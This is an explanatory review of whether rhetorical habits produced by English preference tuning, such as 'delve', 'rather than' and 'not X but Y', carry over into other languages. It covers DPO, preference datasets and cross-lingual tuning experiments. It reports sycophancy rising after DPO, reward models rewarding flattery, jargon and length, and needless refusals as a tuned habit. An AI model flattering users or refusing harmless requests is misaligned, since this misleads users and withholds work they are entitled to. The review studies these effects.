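# Whether rhetorical habits from English preference tuning carry over into other languages

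## What preference tuning is and what carrying over would mean

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models judged better than the alternatives. It comes late, when the model can already write fluently, and many researchers suspect that it encourages stylistic habits such as favouring words like "delve", sentences of the form "not X but Y", flattery, overconfidence and needless refusals. Most of the published judgements concern English answers, but the models write in dozens of languages, and some of the same complaints arise in other languages. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) note in *Not X, but When* that Chinese commentators single out the Mandarin counterpart of "not X but Y" as a mark of machine writing. Whether the English judgements cause these habits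 in other languages depends on what each step of the training does.

### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

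All later training is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its classic form, which turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original SFT model. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with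 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

SFT and preference tuning can both change a model's style. In SFT, the model learns to imitate text that somebody wrote, including its habits. In preference tuning, the rater usually just picks between texts that a model produced, so a habit can become more common only if some of the answers already have it and raters tend to prefer those answers.

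### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without either. Their method, DPO, trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and it matters here because openly released models often use it. It gives each answer $y$ a score:

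$$s(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Training then lowers a quantity called the loss, which depends on the gap between the scores of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\right]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
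- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

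The score (an "implicit reward") measures how far training has moved an answer's probability from its reference value. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the estimated probability that a rater picks $y_w$.

Take an invented case. A gardener asks why tomatoes crack. The rejected answer is that uneven watering splits the skin. The chosen answer is that the cause is not too little water but uneven watering. Both are correct, and the rater liked the one with the contrast slightly better. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and let the log-probabilities be these:

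| Answer | Under the reference model | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (with "not X but Y") | −24 | −20 | +4 |
| Rejected (plain) | −20 | −23 | −3 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After training, the two scores differ by $0.1 \times (4 - (-3)) = 0.7$. Since $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, the loss has fallen to 0.403. The model was about 55 times ($e^4$) more likely to write the plain answer than the contrastive one, and is now about 20 times ($e^3$) more likely to write the contrastive one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the negated score difference, so this pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.33 during training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift would have reduced the loss to 0.03, so a larger $\beta$ lets the model reach a given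 loss with a smaller departure from the reference.

Training raises the probability of the whole chosen answer, whatever the rater's reason for choosing it, so the "not X but Y" becomes more likely along with the advice about watering. A single pair has little effect, but if raters choose answers with this construction even slightly more often, the effect adds up over tens of thousands of pairs.

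The formula also has no term for languages outside the dataset. If every pair in $\mathcal{D}$ is English, training never computes the probability of a Czech answer, so it doesn't measure how the model's Czech changes. But the model uses the same parameters $\theta$ for Czech, so habits learned from English could carry over. Only experiments can show whether they do.

### How much of the data is English

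The language mix of open preference datasets depends a good deal on the year. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all the general-purpose preference datasets released from 2022 to 2024 contain only English. These include UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 samples labelled by GPT-4 and was used to train many open DPO models. The exception is OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, but its data is concentrated in a few languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) counts 61,278 English items, 26,811 Spanish, 13,336 Russian, 756 Japanese and 76 Arabic in OpenAssistant's second release.

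*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), however, introduced Community Alignment, a later collection with annotators in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. The French government also runs a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe those votes in *compar:IA*.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Not in English | Figures from |
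|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 0% | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1% | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 19.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 66% | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |
| compar:IA | over 250,000 | about 91% of prompts | Termignon and colleagues |

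It is fair to describe the open preference data released up to 2024 as English, but not the data released since. This description also leaves out unreleased data. *CAPO* (2025) names four earlier projects that built multilingual preference data and never published them.

Commercial developers disclose much less. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their dataset was over 96% English, but that was in 2022. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including the language composition of their training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies were most opaque. Termignon and colleagues think commercial systems probably collect large amounts of multilingual interaction data. So the claim that a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic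 or Google was tuned on English preferences is an assumption, because outsiders can check this only for open models with published data.

### What counts as a rhetorical habit

A rhetorical habit is a word, construction or stance that a model uses more often than comparable human writers do, or uses where the context does not call for it. These two criteria need different measurements.

The first half concerns frequency. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, cut news sentences in half, gave a model the first half, and compared its continuation with the one the journalist had written. For each word $w$ the measure is

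$$\text{LPR}(w) = \log\frac{\ell_M(w)}{\ell_H(w)}$$

where $\ell_M(w)$ is the share of model continuations that contain $w$ within a 12-token window and $\ell_H(w)$ the share of human ones, with a small correction so that a count of zero does not break the formula. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 model continuations and 16 human ones. That gives a log ratio of 5.75, or roughly 314 times the human rate.

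Such a figure depends on the human text used as the baseline. Juzek took the sentences from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so that the baseline would not contain chatbot prose. The baseline also varies by genre. In the Chinese human texts that Peng and colleagues assembled, the "not X but Y" construction occurs 0.2 times per 10,000 characters in professional material and 1.3 times in general question answering. Comparing a model with the wrong genre could therefore make its relative use of the construction look about six times too high or too low.

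Appropriateness is separate from frequency, because most of these expressions have proper uses. Peng and colleagues give the example of a reply saying that the bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk. If the user has reported that a faster processor did not help, the reply corrects a plausible explanation. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, it rejects a view that no one holds, and if the answer has already ruled the CPU out, it is repetitive. They call a use defective if it is wrong or misattributes a view, optional if it is correct but unneeded, and substantive if it makes a needed correction. Under these labels, just over half of 307 model uses were optional, as were 11 of 33 human uses, so appropriateness needs a human baseline as much as frequency does. Appropriateness is also harder to measure. Two annotators with training in linguistics agreed on the top-level label in 77 of 100 cases.

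Whether a stance is a habit depends almost entirely on whether it is appropriate. Praise is a habit (sycophancy) when the model gives it regardless of whether the user is right, and refusal is a habit when the request was harmless. A raw count of refusals is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked for.

### Carry-over as a causal claim

Carry-over is a change in behaviour in one language that tuning in another language causes. In symbols, let $h_L(\pi)$ be the rate of some habit when model $\pi$ writes in language $L$. Take one SFT model, keep a copy of it as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and tune another copy on English preference pairs only to get $\pi_{\text{en}}$. Carry-over into $L$ is then

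$$C_L = h_L(\pi_{\text{en}}) - h_L(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Carry-over differs from the excess over human writers. Suppose English tuning raises a model's use of a construction in $L$ from one to three per 10,000 characters, while human writers use it twice. Carry-over is then two per 10,000 characters, and the excess is one. If the human rate were four, carry-over would be the same but the model would not be overusing the construction. A model can also badly overuse a construction in $L$ with no carry-over.

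Even a positive $C_L$ does not show which part of the English data caused the effect. Tuning might make a model more formal or more long-winded in every language, and the construction might become more common as a side effect. Attributing the effect to the construction itself requires comparing two models trained on the same pairs, except that edits remove the construction from one set. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind for Mandarin that keeps the starting model, data sources, amount of training and prompts fixed and repeats the training with several random seeds.

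Whether the tuning data is really English only also needs checking. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) warns that stray foreign text in a supposedly monolingual training corpus can create cross-lingual ability, and something similar could happen with tuning data. When Peng and colleagues searched the preference data of Tülu 3, an open post-training project, they found the Mandarin construction 145 times in chosen answers and 91 times in rejected ones. Those counts are tiny in a set of some 270,000 pairs, but they mean that a rise in the construction's use in Mandarin after tuning on Tülu is not purely an effect of English.

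An early hint that tuning carries over between languages came from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its tuning data, and that GPT-3 needed more careful prompting to do the same. But following instructions is a general skill rather than a rhetorical habit, and supervised fine-tuning may have produced it as easily as preference tuning.

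### Other ways to get the same habit

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) predicts how carry-over would affect vocabulary. If preference tuning makes models favour certain words, and its data are largely English, the words they favour in other languages should be translations of the English ones, or near-equivalents from formal writing. However, several other mechanisms can produce the same words.

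One is English influence from pretraining. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collect the published figures: English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training text and 90% of Llama 2's. Termignon and colleagues cite a count that puts French at 0.16% of Llama 2's. Most developers do not publish such numbers, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates them from text that open-weight models generate at random. Its estimates of the English share are well above the share in Common Crawl, the web archive behind much training data. A model trained on so much English might follow English patterns when it writes French, before anyone tunes it. The habit could even come from a particular kind of web page, since *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on "not X but Y", points to copywriting and motivational posts as places where the construction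 is common. If pretraining is the source, the base model should already show the habit in $L$.

Tuning data in $L$ are another possible source of the habit. Because such data are scarce, developers often translate English material or have a model write examples. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. For each prompt they paired an answer written directly in the language with one translated from English, and the grader ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Translation leaves traces known as translationese, such as source-language word order, and Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, note that it can also distort the preference signal. If an English-tuned model writes Polish training examples full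 of its habitual phrases, the next model learns those phrases from Polish text. English tuning is then an indirect cause of the habit, but the habit passed from English to Polish in the earlier model.

The habit may also come from the graders. A reward model that gives higher scores to "not X but Y" in Mandarin will produce the habit through Mandarin pairs, without any English ones. But the reward model may have learned that preference from English judgements. That would be carry-over inside the reward model, and a study of the chat model alone would miss it.

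Weak competence in $L$ could produce the habit even if no one preferred the phrase, because a model that is weak in a language may rely on a few safe phrases. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* reports scores about 10 points lower in Russian than in English on tasks that should not depend on language, though Russian is the second most frequent language in Common Crawl. If weak competence is the cause, the habit should be worst in low-resource languages and fade as models improve, and the overused phrases should not especially resemble those on the English list.

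Sometimes a habit that seems to have carried over from English may simply be normal in the other language. Corrective negation is ordinary in Mandarin, and a phrase that sounds like a chatbot to an English speaker may be standard in a Korean abstract.

### Three premises and the comparisons that test them

The case that English preference tuning causes habits in other languages rests on three premises.

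1. The habits come from preference tuning. The test is to compare a base model with its tuned version, ideally with the SFT model in between. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 in this way. The Instruct version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety work, so the two endpoints alone cannot isolate the preference stage. A comparison of tuned models with human writers, with no base model, is weaker still, and *Artificial Epanorthosis* concedes that its own measurements cannot settle the cause for this reason.

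2. Tuning in English changes behaviour in other languages. The test is to tune on English alone and measure elsewhere. Dang and colleagues did so with Aya 23 8B, a model that had gone through SFT in 23 languages but no preference tuning, and set the English-only version beside versions tuned on five and on all 23 languages. Their outcome was how often a judge preferred the answers overall. That can establish that something crosses over, without showing that a habit does.

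3. The habits in other languages have no better explanation. The basic test is a human baseline in $L$, matched for genre, which removes ordinary usage from the list. The remaining rivals need comparisons of their own: the base model in $L$ for pretraining, an inspection of the tuning data for translated or machine-written text, and a check on what the graders reward in $L$.

The premises have to hold for the same habit. Evidence that preference tuning produced "nuanced" in English abstracts, even combined with evidence that English tuning makes a model less toxic in Hindi, doesn't support a conclusion about Hindi vocabulary unless word choice carries over between languages the way reduced toxicity does.

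## Where the habits come from in English

### "Delve" and the raters

Researchers first looked for the habits in single words. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts on PubMed in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found about 7,300 words whose use had risen significantly between those years. They skipped words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and collected 50 whose rise did not. ChatGPT-3.5 overused 21 of these, including "intricate" and "underscores", when it wrote abstracts.

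Possible causes of ChatGPT's overuse of words such as "delve" included the pretraining text, the example answers used in fine-tuning, the model's architecture, the scientific genre and feedback from human raters. Pretraining text looked like an unlikely cause because the words were far rarer in Wikipedia, preprint abstracts and a large news corpus than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Juzek and Ward found no national variety of English in which the words were especially common, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria.

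They also ran human and ChatGPT abstracts through the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. The two kinds of abstract scored about the same with the base model (1.616 and 1.633), but ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable to the chat model (0.886 against 1.051). Post-training had therefore moved Llama towards ChatGPT's prose. But the measure covers whole abstracts, so the 21 words may have contributed little to the difference. The shift could also have come from either SFT or preference tuning, since Llama 2's post-training included both.

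A rating experiment with 201 participants in India was inconclusive too. Participants showed no significant overall preference between abstracts with and without the words, but they disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with ChatGPT. The design also biased the test against the words, since ChatGPT had to include them whether or not they suited the content.

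Juzek and Ward fixed this in their 2025 follow-up. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them more than the human authors had in the real second halves. Juzek and Ward scored each word in proportion to its percentage increase. Instruct then wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They discarded any abstract that contained "delve" or another notorious word, and for 30 of the sets they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one of similar length. Raters compared two texts that the same model had written from the same keywords, with no instruction to favor particular words.

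Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, the experiment recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. After exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

The 52.4% preference rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The main significance test (p < 0.01) treats all ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but its z-value of 33.2 tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, when the question is whether it exceeds 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, short of conventional significance.

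The preference also reversed for "nuanced", the word at the top of the list. Raters chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, against 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stuck out, as "delve" had. If so, a habit can persist after raters lose the preference that created it, and experiments with today's raters may not reveal its origin.

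### "Rather than" in research papers

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the construction "rather than" in 4,744 natural language processing papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its rate rose from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words.

They also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Working from 2019 papers, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, no more than the original papers did. The much newer GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times, and three recent Claude models used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times. So the habit is more recent than "delve" and appears in models from more than one developer.

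Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. One labelled 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying; the other labelled 0% and 8.3%. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying (Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But annoying uses tended to disparage the rejected alternative more than legitimate ones did. Many were also disavowals, in which writers qualify the status of their own claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate sample, none of the 40 uses from 2019 were disavowals, compared with 11% of those from 2026 and 28% of those by GPT-5.6-sol.

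Zamaraeva and colleagues compared chosen and rejected answers in four English datasets to find out whether raters favor answers that use the construction. GPT-4 judged the pairs in UltraFeedback, GPT-4o judged those in Tülu 3, and people judged those in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. An odds ratio above 1 means that raters chose answers with the construction more often than answers without it, after adjustment for length.

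| Dataset | rather than | instead of | not X but Y | X, not Y | not only X but Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Tülu 3 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.13 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the GPT judges did, and the GPT judges disfavoured plain "not X but Y". These are correlations, so raters may have chosen answers containing "rather than" because those answers were more careful or better informed.

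A test on single sentences comes closer to isolating the effect of "rather than". The researchers took 424 sentences containing the phrase and had four open reward models score each one as written, with the "rather than" clause deleted, and with that clause replaced by a non-contrastive one of the same length. All four models scored the original above the shortened version, but adding the substitute clause produced most of the same gain, so much of the preference was for more text. The original still beat the substitute in 67% to 71% of sentences, depending on the model. But because each sentence had only one substitute, the models may have been rewarding the original clause's content, not its contrastive form. Among the sentences from 2019, the advantage was clear for only two of the four models.

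UltraFeedback also contains a natural experiment on honesty, because its models answered under randomly assigned instructions, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that models name a stronger claim and disavow it because this looks well calibrated, and that preference tuning rewards looking well calibrated. The judges for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 rated honesty among other qualities. But the experiment changed only the prompt, and the models dated from 2023, so it can't show that training for honesty has the same effect.

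The most direct test of preference tuning found no increase in the use of "rather than". Tülu 3 8B has public checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When writing from 2026 papers, the three checkpoints used the phrase 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.11 in the originals. When writing from 2019 papers, they used it 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04 times. Each checkpoint produced fewer than 30 uses in all, so the test could have missed a modest rise, but it would have detected a jump to the level of the commercial models.

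Zamaraeva and colleagues infer that the cause is commercial developers' preference data and objectives. Peng and colleagues found a similar divide for the Mandarin "not X but Y", which is rare in openly released SFT and DPO checkpoints and frequent in commercial models. The inference is plausible, but nobody outside those companies can test it.

### How a slight preference becomes a large excess

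None of these preferences looks big enough to explain a sevenfold rise, let alone the 80-fold rise of "nuanced" in Llama. But preference tuning can amplify them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against staying close to the reference:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

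Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference, as in DPO. Suppose that a phrase adds $\delta$ to an answer's reward and that nothing else differs. The odds that the model uses the phrase then grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. In the model of choice behind DPO, $e^{\delta}$ is the odds ratio of being chosen, so tuning raises that ratio to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is the tenth power:

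| Preference for answers with the phrase | Odds ratio | Growth in the odds of using it |
|---|---|---|
| "Rather than" in Tülu 3 | 1.09 | 2.4 times |
| 52.4% to 47.6, as in the 2025 word experiment | 1.10 | 2.6 times |
| "Rather than" in HelpSteer3 | 1.24 | 8.6 times |
| "Rather than" in HelpSteer2 | 1.37 | 23 times |

Training rarely reaches this optimum, and the calculation assumes that the phrase caused the preference, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect could get. They also make the Tülu result less surprising, since even a doubling of the odds would have been hard to detect in so few papers. A smaller $\beta$ would amplify the preference further. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scored answer, even if its lead is small.

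A separately trained reward model can exaggerate raters' preferences before the chat model is trained on them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset behind many open reward models and found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The researchers then built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. *WorldPM* (2025) also found that preference models rely on style more than people do, though this reliance shrank as the models and their training data grew.

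Raters compare single answers, so they don't see how often a phrase recurs across a long text or thousands of chats. One annotator found 11.5% of the 2026 uses of "rather than" annoying. If uses annoy independently of one another, a text with $k$ of them contains at least one annoying use with probability $1-(1-0.115)^k$. That is 11.5% for a short answer with one use and 52% for a paper with six, the median in 2026. The same person would rarely have reason to penalise the phrase when rating short answers, but would be annoyed by it in about half of such papers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues more generally that a metric that scores outputs one at a time cannot detect a loss of variety, because each output may be good by itself.

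In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a verbal habit in its models to a reward used in training. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two-thirds of them came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage that personality favoured outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over outputs for the same tasks without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words became more common without the prompt by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many model outputs containing the words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. A reward can therefore create a verbal habit that spreads beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded, and SFT can pass that habit on to the next model.

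### What pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contribute

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes that models' use of the em dash originates in pretraining. Much web text is in markdown, which uses plain characters to mark headings, lists and bold type, and often uses dashes and hyphens to mark boundaries. Freeburg argues that models learn to join pieces of text with such marks, and that the em dash persists in prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then raises or lowers its frequency.

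Freeburg had 12 models write essays with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The instruction removed almost all headings, bullets and bold type. GPT-4.1's em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Two Llama models used no em dashes in either condition. Eight human essays averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

GPT-4.1's continued use of em dashes fits the theory, but it would also fit a model that simply doesn't treat punctuation as formatting. There is little evidence from before post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words (four in total), and its Instruct version used none. A model trained on English prose would be expected to produce a few, and 0.49 is well below the human average, so this base model had no excess for post-training to amplify. Freeburg did not count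 dashes in any training corpus and concedes that the theory is hard to falsify, since it can explain a high rate as amplification and a low one as suppression. Pretraining may well explain how models could acquire the habit, but the differences between developers suggest that post-training sets its frequency. Freeburg uses "RLHF" as shorthand for all of post-training, so the measurements don't separate preference tuning from SFT.

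Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, goes further and argues that preference tuning does not worsen stylistic habits. Across 24 features, such as headings, "delve into" and semicolons, four base models and their tuned versions did not differ significantly in how far they departed from human text (all p > 0.25). But average overuse was higher in the tuned version in three of the four pairs, by factors of 2.4 to 13. A few extreme features, above all headings, dominate those averages, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Mahapatra also compared model answers on set topics with a broad mixture of documents, so part of the apparent overuse reflects genre. Mahapatra implies this too, explaining that people mostly ask chatbots for expository prose, which has more headings and lists than text in general.

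One of Mahapatra's figures fits less well with the view that these habits come from preference tuning rather than another source. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced "delve into" more often than any other model in the study, at about 178 times the rate in the human corpus. It might have learned the phrase from ChatGPT's output on the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes the older davinci-002 as OpenAI's last model not trained on text from earlier language models. If later base models have already learned from chatbot prose, comparing them with their tuned versions understates what post-training originally contributed.

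Even so, in most comparisons, base models are closer to human style than tuned models are. In the *Benchmark*, the base version of Llama 3.1 matched English human texts best overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study of 66 linguistic features. In that study, tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and Llama's base models were closer to human writing than its tuned ones.

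That still leaves the question of which stage of post-training produces the habits. Juzek and Ward treated preference tuning as the most plausible source of Llama's favoured words because nobody had shown that instruction tuning contributes to them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. The study removed an "AI-sounding" component from the Tülu and OLMo models at each stage of post-training and measured how much less often a commercial detector, Pangram, flagged their text. The component was generally strongest after instruction tuning (SFT). In the Tülu family, removing it at that stage cut detection by 51 percentage points for college essays and 59 for scientific abstracts. DPO and reinforcement learning mattered more in some genres, such as news articles and, for OLMo, scientific abstracts.

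A detector's verdict doesn't measure how often any one habit appears. Also, if SFT examples come from an earlier chat model, SFT can copy habits which that model got from preference tuning, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. A strong effect of SFT in one model therefore doesn't rule out preference tuning as the original source.

### How firmly the evidence ties each habit to preference tuning

Sycophancy has the strongest link to preference tuning, because researchers have observed it increasing at that stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that agreement with the user more than doubled after DPO in OLMo 3 7B, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports a sharp rise after DPO in a larger OLMo model. The goblins are also well explained, though by a reward for a personality rather than by general judgements of quality.

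There is good evidence that the overuse of words such as "nuanced" and "underscore" comes from post-training, but only suggestive evidence that it comes from the preference stage in particular. Llama's Instruct version uses these words far more than its base version, but raters' preference for them was slight and statistically fragile. Human raters prefer "rather than" and reward models score it higher, yet the one open model tested stage by stage did not acquire the habit.

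There is even less evidence that preference tuning causes the English "not X but Y". GPT judges tended to reject it, and whether models overuse it depends on genre. *Artificial Epanorthosis* found that Claude models used it and its close variants about twice as often as people did in speeches, but only a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested. Nobody has separated the effect of preference tuning on em dash use from that of supervised fine-tuning.

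The first premise is therefore better supported for post-training as a whole than for preference tuning in particular. A test of preference tuning alone could miss carry-over from earlier training. If a model learned "underscore" from its SFT examples, tuning it on English preference pairs might not change its vocabulary in other languages, even though earlier English training had shaped that vocabulary.

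## Experiments that tune in one language and test in others

The second premise, that tuning in English changes behaviour in other languages, is easier to test than the first because researchers can choose the language of the training data. Most of these experiments measure overall quality, and only a few measure a specific trait such as answer length.

### English preference data and 22 other languages

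Dang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, on Aya 23 8B. They used three versions of the preference data, each with 50,000 prompts: one in English only, one in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) and one in 23 languages. Aya's supervised fine-tuning had already covered 23 languages, so an "unseen" language is one missing only from the preference data.

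They also compared two training methods. DPO is offline, so it learns from a fixed set of answers, which here came from two other models. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is online. During training, the model writes two new answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the higher-scoring answer becomes more likely.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with those of the original Aya on 200 test prompts per language. It could rate the two answers as tied, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement if the tuned model won more often than it lost.

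| Preference data | Method | Wins in unseen languages | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% | 2.0 |
| English only | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% | 7.0 |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.8 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% | 19.4 |

English-only tuning with RLOO therefore improved answers in the 22 other languages. The result for DPO is less certain, because its gain of 2.0 percentage points could be chance. The difference between wins and losses would have a standard error of about 1.4 points even if all 4,400 comparisons were independent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the prompts are translations of the same 200 questions.

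In English, DPO's wins exceeded its losses by 18.5 points, against 9.0 for RLOO, so its weak result in other languages did not come from a failure to learn. Roughly a ninth of DPO's English gain appeared in the other languages, compared with about three quarters of RLOO's. These fractions are rough because each English figure rests on 200 comparisons. The DPO runs also used $\beta = 0.5$, while the RLOO runs used $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate ten times as high, so the RLOO models may simply have moved further from the original.

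Training on five languages improved performance in unseen languages much more than training on English did. One reason may be that variety helps a model generalise. Another may be that the multilingual pairs discouraged text that sounds translated, which the English pairs could not do. In each non-English pair, one answer was a translation, and it was usually the rejected one. A model could learn to avoid such text in Polish or Korean without having learned anything else about what raters prefer.

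### An English-tuned model as a grader of other languages

Yang and colleagues began with two openly released versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with SFT and the other the same model after DPO on UltraFeedback, whose preference pairs are all English. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win these comparisons if its answers were no longer than its opponent's.

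| Language | Length-controlled win rate after SFT | After English DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0% | 17.2% | 8.2 |
| Russian | 4.0% | 11.1% | 7.1 |
| French | 4.7% | 11.6% | 6.8 |
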